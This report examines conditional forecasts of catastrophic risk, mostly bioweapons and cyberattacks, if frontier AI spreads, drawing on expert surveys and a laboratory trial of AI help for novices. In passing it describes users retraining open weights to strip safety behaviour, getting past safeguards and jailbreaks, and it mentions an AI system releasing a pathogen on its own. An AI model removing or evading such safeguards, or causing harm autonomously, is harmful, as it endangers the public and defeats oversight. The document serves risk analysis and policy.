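# Forecasting Catastrophic Risk if Frontier AI Spreads to Non-State Actors and Smaller States

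## What a forecast conditional on the spread of AI says

A conditional risk forecast estimates how likely or how large a harm would be if a stated event happened. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of climate scientists projecting global temperatures under several pollution scenarios. In AI policy, the stated event is often diffusion, the spread of a capability from the companies that first built it to other actors who can use it, including individuals, criminal and terrorist groups, and states outside the great powers.

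The capabilities at issue are those of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term for general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They thought no model then in public use had reached that point, but they listed rapid proliferation among their reasons for regulation. By 2026 the AI company Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), it solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier, and Anthropic gave early access only to selected firms.

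The obvious worry about proliferation is misuse, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also warns that a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange if more actors can do frontier development. A forecast of misuse alone omits this indirect risk.

### From a conditional risk to an overall one

Write $H$ for the harm and $D$ for diffusion. $P(H \mid D)$ is the probability of the harm given that diffusion happens, and the overall probability is a weighted average over the two cases:

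$$P(H) = P(H \mid D)\,P(D) + P(H \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)$$

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of diffusion at 60%, and the risk of a catastrophe at 2% if diffusion happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. The overall risk is $0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.005 \times 0.4 = 0.014$, or 1.4%. Reporting the risk as 2% would overstate the forecaster's estimate, because the 2% applies only if diffusion happens.

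A second forecaster might give diffusion only a 20% chance but think it would be much worse, with a 5% risk if it happens and the same 0.5% if it doesn't. Her overall risk is also 1.4%, so the two would appear to agree if asked only for the total. christian (2023) made this case for conditional questions in *Metaculus Introduces New 'Conditional Pair' Forecast Questions for Making Conditional Predictions*, when the forecasting site Metaculus began to pose them in pairs, one for each outcome of the condition. The site's forecasters gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below a market value of $1 trillion if Microsoft's Bing won 5% of the search market, and 44% if it did not.

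The two forecasters also differ in how much they would learn from finding out whether diffusion will happen. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) ranked 75 questions about AI roughly by how far the answer would move a forecaster's estimate of AI-caused extinction, weighted by how likely each answer is. A simple version of this measure is the average size of the shift in percentage points. The first forecaster moves up 0.6 points with probability 60% or down 0.9 points with probability 40%, an average of 0.72 points. The second moves up 3.6 points with probability 20% or down 0.9 points with probability 80%, an average of 1.44 points, which is twice as much even though both start from the same total.

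### What the condition has to fix

"Dangerous AI spreads" is too vague a condition to forecast on, because two people could look at the same future and disagree about whether it had happened. McCaslin and colleagues spent much of their effort on this problem. For example, they turned an interview prompt about AI systems taking administrative power away from people into a question with thresholds, such as AI systems freezing assets for over a year in a way that affects at least 1% of a country's population. A condition about the spread of AI needs to be equally precise about the capability, the users and their terms of access, and the date.

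The forecast has to define the capability by task. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts diffusion from the moment an actor can use an "adequate" substitute for the capability, and points out that one model might replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion. A general statement that some open model has "caught up" doesn't establish that it is an adequate substitute for either task.

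Descriptions of users are often vague or missing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. One developer, Magic, specified a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Several policies describe no attacker. Others mention only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and a forecast of what "low-skilled actors" would do with a model is vague for the same reason.

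Access to a model can range from internal use at the developer, to vetted access for chosen customers, to public access through the developer's servers, to open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters. Zhang places the important boundary just before open weights. Until the model is downloaded, the developer can still monitor usage, tighten filters, close accounts or switch the model off, but it can do none of these afterward.

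A conditional forecast involves two dates, one for when the capability arrives and one for when the harm would occur. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey that specified both. Experts estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI systems reached certain test results in the first quarter of 2026. A forecast that omits the period for the harm can be badly misread, since a constant 2% risk per year is about 18% over ten years. Commey also treats the release of a model's weights and their effective use as separate events, because an actor that has a model may not be able to do anything with it.

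### Which actors, and how a capability reaches them

Individuals are the most numerous of these actors and have the fewest resources. Criminal groups have more skill and organisation, but they mostly want money, which steers them towards ransomware and data theft and away from attacks that bring in no money. Terrorist groups may want mass harm. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes them as currently short of resources, which AI tools could change, and as somewhat open to deterrence, because foreign groups risk retaliation that could end their operations and domestic groups risk prosecution. Smaller states have budgets, laboratories and legal cover at home, but they usually lack a frontier developer. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The great powers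 gain least from the spread of frontier AI because they can build or obtain such systems anyway, so most of the harm they could do belongs in the estimate of risk that assumes no spread.

Another way to sort attackers is by the operations they can carry out. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, uses five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) adopts for AI-assisted attacks. Hobbyist hackers are at OC1, crime syndicates are in the middle, and the top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable states are at OC5. According to Zhang, a typical OC2 operation is one person proficient in information security who has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. The tiers leave out motive, so a forecast also needs an estimate of how many people at each tier would want to carry out an attack.

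A capability can reach these actors by at least six routes:

- The developer, or a rival with a comparable model, releases open weights. Users can then retrain the model to remove its safety behaviour.
- The developer offers public access through its servers, and some users get past the safeguards.
- An intermediary with an account resells access to people whom the developer would turn away.
- Someone steals the weights, or an insider leaks them.
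- A competitor trains its own model on the outputs of the more capable one, a technique known as distillation.
- Another group develops the capability independently.

Independent development gets easier with time, even if no existing model is released or stolen. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance, so more actors can afford to reach it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats the same trend as a reason to prepare defences that reduce the damage after a capability has spread, because restrictions on models become less feasible as smaller actors become able to train them.

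An actor needs only one of these routes to work, so in Commey's model, which gives each route its own rate, the capability arrives when the first route succeeds. If theft would take three years and a rival's open release will come in eight months, even perfect security against theft would not delay it. A lag that short is plausible. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the UK AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier.

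But who gets the capability depends on the route. Theft by one state's intelligence service might add a single, very able user, while open weights add everyone with suitable hardware. According to Google DeepMind's safety policy, quoted by Zhang, the low- to medium-resourced actors who would probably gain most from AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of model theft at the level of an OC3 group. They depend on somebody else releasing, leaking or reselling the model. So a forecast "given diffusion" that doesn't distinguish the routes averages over situations with very different numbers of potential attackers.

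### Harm in worlds with diffusion, and harm caused by diffusion

Even when the condition is well specified, $P(H \mid D)$ can be misleading, because it describes the worlds in which diffusion happens, and those worlds may be unusual in other ways that affect the harm.

*Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post by a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes splitting the future into a few types of world and asking how bad each would be. This section uses two equally likely types, one with weak defences and one with strong defences. Frontier AI is plausibly more likely to spread in worlds with weak defences, since a government that neglects software patching and disease surveillance may well also neglect the security of AI developers.

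| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of possible worlds | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of diffusion | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of harm with diffusion | 2% | 0.5% |
| Risk of harm without diffusion | 1% | 0.25% |

Diffusion doubles the risk in both columns. Of the worlds where diffusion happens, 80% have weak defences, so $P(H \mid D) = 0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 0.5\% = 1.7\%$. Of the worlds where it doesn't, only 20% have weak defences, so $P(H \mid \text{not } D) = 0.2 \times 1\% + 0.8 \times 0.25\% = 0.4\%$. The risk is therefore 4.25 times as high in worlds with diffusion, but more than half of this apparent effect comes from the weak defences that tend to accompany diffusion.

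The causal effect is the change in risk when diffusion is switched on or off in every world, with the mix of worlds kept at half and half. The risk is then 1.25% with diffusion and 0.625% without, a ratio of 2. Statisticians write the causal quantity as $P(H \mid do(D))$, the probability of harm if someone brings $D$ about, as opposed to merely observing it. A minister who read the conditional forecasts as causal would expect a complete block on diffusion to lower overall risk in this example from 1.05% to 0.4%, but the block would lower it only to 0.625%.

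The bias can also make diffusion look safer than it is. This could happen if developers and governments hold back models when defences are weak, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview over cybersecurity concerns. Swapping the two chances of diffusion in the table, to 20% in weak worlds and 80% in strong ones, gives a conditional risk of 0.8% with diffusion and 0.85% without. Diffusion then appears slightly protective, even though it still doubles the risk in every world.

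This is the difference between correlation and causation, and people who study prediction markets have argued over it for years. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight compares conditional forecasts to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. People with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin does little. Anders_H had made the same point more generally in a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. The economist Robin Hanson advocates using such markets for decisions, but he conceded in 2013 that a decision can reveal hidden information held by the people who made it. In a later reply to Dynomight, he maintained that market estimates converge on whichever conditional probability is most profitable to bet on,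 and that decision makers should want that one.

Which figure to use depends on who is asking. An emergency planner who learns that a dangerous model has leaked, and who doesn't know how good the defences are, should use 1.7%, since the leak itself is evidence that they are weak. A government deciding whether to permit a release should use the causal figures, because its own decision is not new evidence about the defences. Surveys don't always separate causes from evidence. McCaslin and colleagues say that the links in their trees can be causal but need not be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak twice as high if a future laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. That result would be evidence about what AI can do, not a cause of the outbreak.

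Forecasters can get closer to the causal effect of AI's spread by including the confounding factor in the condition, estimating the risk separately for AI spreading when defences are weak and when they are strong. They can also build a model in which only the AI-related inputs change. This works to the extent that the modeller has correctly identified what would stay the same.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check afterwards because only one of the alternative conditions ever occurs, and the forecast can influence which one. For example, an alarming estimate of the harm if a model is openly released may persuade its developer not to release it, and then nobody can score the estimate.

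### Uplift, baseline and expected harm

Conditional risk estimates use a few standard quantities. The baseline risk is the estimated risk without the AI capability in question. Uplift is the risk that AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists three forms of uplift: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack better-defended targets. Expected harm is the probability or frequency of an event multiplied by the size of its harm, usually per year.

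Suppose attackers attempt a type of attack 100 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $50 million in damage. The baseline expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 120 and the success rate to 3%, the expected number of successes is 3.6 a year and the expected harm is $180 million, an uplift of $80 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $20 million, and the higher success rate alone $50 million. The remaining $10 million comes from applying the increase in the success rate to the 20 extra attempts.

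*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes that AI draws people less skilled than existing attackers into elite forms of intrusion, where most of them fail. If newcomers add 50 attempts with a 0.5% success rate to an original 100 with a 2% success rate, the average success rate falls to 1.5%, but the expected number of successes rises from 2 to 2.25. A falling success rate therefore doesn't prove that AI is harmless.

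Experimenters can measure some kinds of uplift directly by giving one group of volunteers an AI model and another group only the tools they would otherwise have. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. This doesn't imply four times as many successful attacks, because attackers need more than knowledge. Uplift also depends on the baseline, since a new open-weight model may give a large uplift over internet search but little over the open models people already have. If each release is compared only with the one before, a large total increase in risk can go unnoticed. Five successive increases of 10%, for example, raise the risk by 61%.

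Most of these inputs are uncertain, often by a factor of ten or more, so multiplying best guesses together gives a misleading answer. Suppose the number of attempts a year is 1, 10 or 100, and the chance of success per attempt is 0.1%, 1% or 10%, with each value equally likely. The middle values give 0.1 expected successes a year. Averaging over all nine combinations gives about 1.37, nearly fourteen times as many, and about 80% of that comes from the combination in which both inputs are high.

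Modellers deal with this by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many thousands of times, which produces a distribution of outcomes as well as an average. The inputs may be correlated, and the draws should reflect that. If attempts are more likely to succeed when there are more of them, so that both inputs are low, middling or high together, the average in this small example rises from 1.37 successes a year to about 3.4.

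## A survey of experts on AI and human-caused epidemics

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with accurate records on earlier questions) to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI systems could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The Institute published the study in July 2025 and called it the largest ever on expert views of how large language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

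### The respondents and the questions

The Institute recruited its experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. Most had a doctorate. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity have thought about the question more than most biologists, but some probably went because they were already worried. The group's estimates may therefore be higher than those of biologists in general.

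Each respondent estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic for 2028, and then how it would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI could do by early 2026. One scenario was "AI matching the performance of the top team of experts" on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems in virology experiments. The top team was the best of five teams of virologists. Other scenarios concerned practical ability, such as the share of non-experts who could synthesise a living virus with AI's help.

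The troubleshooting condition specifies what AI can do and by when, but not who can use it. A respondent could imagine that only vetted customers had the model, or that everyone did. The outcome is also broad. When the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed forecasters on almost the same outcome, it defined "human-caused" to include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. Some of the 0.3% is therefore the risk of leaks from ordinary research, which would exist without AI or an attacker.

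### How much the estimates rose

The superforecasters started slightly higher than the experts but reacted very differently to the troubleshooting test.

| Condition | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches the top team on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI gives non-experts practical help at several stages, including enabling 10% of them to synthesise a living virus | 2.3% | 3% |

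In the last row, both groups multiplied their starting estimate by nearly eight, which fits the Institute's description of their results as similar. But for a good test score, the experts multiplied theirs by five and the superforecasters by less than two. The superforecasters seem to have thought that an AI's ability to answer questions about laboratory work is fairly weak evidence that it can help someone do that work. A later trial gives this view some support, since access to AI did not measurably help novices in the laboratory.

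The Institute's charts show group medians with a 95% confidence interval for each median. That interval narrows as more people answer, even if they still disagree, so it is a poor measure of the spread of opinion. The later survey shows the spread better. Its 77 forecasters also had a median of 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. The upper quartile is 200 times the lower, a much larger difference than the fivefold effect of the AI condition.

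A median also ignores how extreme the highest answers are. If five people answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, their median is 0.3% and their mean is about 2.3%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a similar gap among 1,321 surveyed AI researchers, who gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for existential risk from AI. An emergency planner estimating expected deaths has a reason to prefer the mean, but a few careless answers can determine it.

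### What respondents thought closed models were worth

The questions about safeguards come closest to asking what the spread of AI would do. The Forecasting Research Institute told respondents to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise a living virus. It then asked how the risk would change under two measures:

- Frontier models have to be proprietary, meaning that their developers keep the weights closed, and have safeguards against jailbreaking (getting a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse).
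- Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

In the 50% scenario, the median expert estimated the risk at 1.25% without the measures and 0.4% with both. AI had added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the two measures together removed 0.85 points, or about 90% of that increase. They also brought the risk close to baseline in the 10% scenario.

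The 0.4% applies to both measures together, so closed models could account for at most 0.85 points of the reduction, provided that screening does not itself raise the risk. If the two measures are equally effective and work independently, each would cut the added risk to about a third of its size, and closing the models alone would lower the total from 1.25% to about 0.6%. If screening accounts for most of the reduction, closing the models would lower the risk by much less.

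It makes sense to combine closed weights and jailbreaking safeguards in one measure, since safeguards don't last on a downloaded model and a closed model without them will help anyone with an account. The measure would allow millions of people to use capable models, as long as the developer can still refuse requests and close accounts. The reduction is therefore an estimate of the value of that control, not of limiting the number of users.

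The 0.4% is hard to interpret as the effect of a policy. Respondents had to assume that AI "had enabled" half of non-experts to make a virus, and safeguards introduced afterward can't take back what people have learned or downloaded. Respondents may instead have taken the 50% to mean what models could do with their safeguards off, a situation that is much easier to control.

The estimate also depends on which models the requirement covers. A law in one country doesn't bind developers in another, and it doesn't remove open weights already in circulation. An expert who expected a foreign developer to release a comparable model within a year should have given a number well above 0.4%. The low median suggests that most experts imagined a requirement that covered nearly every capable model and safeguards that mostly held. The 0.4% figure is therefore better read as the risk if containment succeeds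 than as the risk if governments attempt it.

### When the capabilities arrived

Most experts thought AI would reach the capabilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected AI to match the top team on the troubleshooting test only after 2030. But the Institute, working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies pandemic prevention, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialties. The Institute thought AI had probably also reached a second threshold, for answering long-form questions about biological threats.

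By the following winter, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all outperformed expert virologists on the test, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit. Novices can use some of this ability, at least on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

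An error of at least five years is large for a capability that was a few months away. It undermines the 0.3% estimate, because people gave that number while believing that the dangerous capabilities were probably a long way off. It doesn't refute the conditional estimates, since a biologist who misjudges the pace of AI can still be right about what a capable model would let people do.

### Did the test score stand for something else?

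The condition has come true. Whether this implies that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5% depends on how respondents read the condition.

Suppose $p$ is a forecaster's probability that AI matches the top team by early 2026, and $r$ is her estimate of the risk if it doesn't. If her estimates are consistent, then

$$0.3\% = 1.5\% \times p + r \times (1-p)$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $p$ can be at most 20%. If $p$ is 10%, for example, $r$ is about 0.17%. Group medians don't have to satisfy this equation, but one person could consistently hold both of the experts' estimates only if they thought an early match unlikely, as most of the experts did. Such a person should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to roughly 1.5% on hearing about o3.

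The later survey is a rough check on this, because the Institute began work on it in August 2025, months after the o3 result became public. Its median was again 0.3%, with no sign of a fivefold rise. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, though. The second had a different panel, with 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and its outcome explicitly counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage as well as those that kill 100,000 people.

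One explanation is that respondents in the first survey took the condition to mean that AI in general had advanced much faster than they expected. Someone who expects a capability after 2030, and is told to imagine it in early 2026, will naturally also imagine more capable AI agents and better software for biological design. Those advances would raise the risk for reasons that have little to do with a troubleshooting test. When o3 then matched the virologists and little else had changed, forecasters could reasonably decide that the test was easier than they had assumed. If so, a large part of the 1.2-point rise did not come from the tested capability.

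It's also possible that many people in the second survey hadn't heard about o3's result, or that they would have reacted less to the condition in the first place. The Institute said it planned to survey the original experts again, which would help separate these explanations.

The same ambiguity affects the safeguard questions. In a world where all major economies require screening, governments take biological threats seriously and probably also pay for disease surveillance and vaccines. If respondents factored these into the 0.4%, that figure overstates what the two measures would achieve on their own.

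### State and non-state attackers in the 2022 tournament

The 2025 question counts an epidemic from any human cause, so it doesn't measure how much of the added risk comes from individuals and terrorist groups and how much from states. An earlier project by the Institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had separate questions on bioweapons attacks by states and by non-state actors, each with thresholds of 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. It defined a non-state actor as any person or group not officially affiliated with a government.

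Bridget Williams, writing with the Institute, reports that forecasters first made individual forecasts and then worked in teams, which had to write down the strongest case for their median and for higher and lower numbers. Most started from the historical record and counted only attacks that would have met the question's threshold. The resulting base rate was zero for non-state attacks. It was above zero only for state attacks at the lower threshold, mainly because of Japan's use of bioweapons against China in the Second World War.

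Most teams then argued that technology would make it easier to create dangerous pathogens, so more actors could do it. The main counterargument was about motive. Bioweapons are hard to aim and expensive to develop, and many forecasters couldn't see why a state or a group would choose them over guns or bombs. Others thought that a state without nuclear weapons might want bioweapons as a deterrent, and that a few non-state actors might want to kill as many people as possible. If motive is the main constraint, giving many more people the ability adds little risk until it reaches one of the few who would use it, so the risk from diffusion depends more on the number of such people than on the number of users.

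Superforecasters and biorisk experts gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory leaks and for bioweapons use, but the experts gave higher estimates for deaths from engineered pathogens overall. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for each route, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. In either case, we can't attribute the experts' higher overall estimates to concern about terrorists or about states.

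The expert evidence in this comparison is limited. Only 14 participants counted as biorisk experts, 8 of them graduate students, and the Institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Because it worried about spreading dangerous information, it asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, not in the discussions. The seven biorisk experts who completed the final survey gave a combined estimate of 1.01% for human extinction from pathogens by 2100, about 84 times the superforecasters' 0.012%.

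The tournament does help to estimate how bad the epidemic would be, which the 2025 survey leaves open. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the superforecasters' answers into annual rates and gets 0.04% to 0.06% for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population. That is roughly an eighth of the 0.38% that superforecasters gave in 2025 for an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, but 1% of the population is about 80 million people. If each epidemic killed only the minimum number, expected deaths would be around 40,000 a year for the larger one and 380 for the smaller. The two groups answered different questions more than two years apart, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that nearly all of the expected harm comes from the worst epidemics, which a threshold of 100,000 deaths groups with much smaller ones.

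Williams notes another limitation: participants had to build their own guesses about future policy into their forecasts. She proposes instead asking them to forecast the risk under particular policies, as the Institute did in the 2025 survey.

### Harm under business as usual and under mitigation

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a much larger panel and got much higher estimates. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their expertise, dividing their probability for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030.

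The category closest to this report's subject is the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons development and mass harm. Under business as usual, with no new AI-specific mitigations, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophe from this category was 21% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). Under "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments, it was 12%. Assuming a constant risk over five years, these equal about 4.6% and 2.5% a year.

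The two studies measure different things, so the Delphi experts are not necessarily three times as worried as the ones who gave 1.5%. A catastrophe in the Delphi study meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation. A very costly cyberattack that kills nobody would count. The category also includes autonomous weapons and covers every kind of actor, including the great powers. The Delphi figures are also means, while the Institute's are medians, and a few very high answers can raise a mean far above the median.

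The effect of mitigation is hard to compare for similar reasons. The Delphi panel's estimate fell by about 43%, while the two measures in the Institute's survey cut the estimated total risk by 68%. But the Institute named its measures, whereas Saeri and colleagues kept their description of mitigation short because they feared that details such as a spending target would anchor people's answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. They also point out that risks with high starting estimates had more room to fall, so a large drop needn't mean that a risk is easy to reduce.

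Neither scenario specifies how far AI spreads. An expert could have assumed widespread open weights under business as usual and restricted access under mitigation, or the same access in both. The 9-point difference is therefore an estimate of what general mitigation efforts would achieve, and it can't be used to estimate the effect of limiting AI's spread.

### Can people tell 0.3% from 1.5%?

All these numbers assume that people can distinguish one small probability from another. There are reasons to doubt this.

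In the Institute's survey, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a written test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living virus. The second condition is far closer to an actual attack. One could defend this order by arguing that a high test score shows that AI would also help trained biologists. I find it more plausible that many respondents had a rough sense that an alarming development raises the risk to "one or two percent" and applied it to quite different developments.

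In a similarly odd result, the Delphi study's panel gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe within five years, even under pragmatic mitigations. When people divide 100% among five levels of harm, they may put a few points in the top level simply because it's there. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

Practice would normally correct such habits. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* discusses how the frequency and kind of feedback affect overconfidence, and gives weather forecasters as an example of well-calibrated people. Forecasters of rare epidemics get almost no feedback. If the true annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the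 evidence to favour the lower figure by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one, but that evidence would come too late for the forecast to serve its purpose.

Past forecasts of terrorism aren't very reassuring either. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. He also notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

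Respondents may be better at judging relative risk than absolute risk. Someone who can't say whether the baseline is 0.1% or 1% might still have good reason to think that a capability would double the risk rather than multiply it by ten. Because the same people gave estimates with and without each condition, at least some of the errors in their baselines should cancel out in the ratio. But respondents who consider thirteen scenarios in a row may feel that each one should change their estimate, which would inflate the ratios. The ratios are also uncertain, since the experts estimated a fivefold rise and the superforecasters less than a twofold rise.

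Survey designers can reduce some of these problems. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes giving experts precisely worded questions, advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises, and having superforecasters probe their reasoning. Another approach is to split the event into steps that are less rare and easier to check than the epidemic itself. Righetti does this in a model of lone attackers, which estimates the annual risk at 0.15% without AI help and 1.0% with it.

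## Forecasts made before a laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Causing an epidemic with the help of an AI model would require laboratory work, and an experiment can show whether AI helps untrained people do it. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and let about half of them use AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict both numbers. Their median forecasts were 27% for the group with AI and 12% for the group with only the internet.

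### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with AI and the internet and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate on its own. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols or teaching. The scientists who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

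The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The trial therefore comes close to measuring how much an open-weight model of the same ability would help someone who downloaded it.

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it.

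The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, nearly a tripling of the odds of success. Because successes were much rarer than that, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling, but better evidence against the larger effect the team had planned for.

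### Why a later estimate of 1.4 doesn't contradict the main result

The picture looks a little different task by task. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site gives these success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
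| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

After seeing how few participants had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

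The pooled estimate of 1.42 is compatible with the main result of 0.79 because each lies inside the other's interval, although 0.79 is only just above the bottom of the pooled interval. The main result depends on nine successes. With one more success with AI and one fewer without it, the result would have been 1.23. Chance affects the pooled estimate less because it uses every participant's result on every task, including the easier ones where success was common. The same model's estimate of the effect on completing all three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. But the team chose the pooled analysis after the trial had produced too few successes, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis with the same interval.

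Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so the virus results already include any help with the cells. It would therefore be a mistake to compound the 1.42 gain over the three core tasks, which would give an overall factor of about 2.9.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. The steps aren't independent evidence, though, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it. This difference was statistically significant, but the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

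If AI multiplies the 6.6% success rate by 1.32, the rate rises to 8.7%, or about two more successes per hundred novices. At the top of the interval, the rate rises to 15.5%. That increase of about 9 percentage points is close to the 10-point rise that Righetti assumes for a harder virus in his model of lone attackers.

### What the forecasters got wrong

Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, both with AI and without it.

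| Median forecast of completing all core tasks | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

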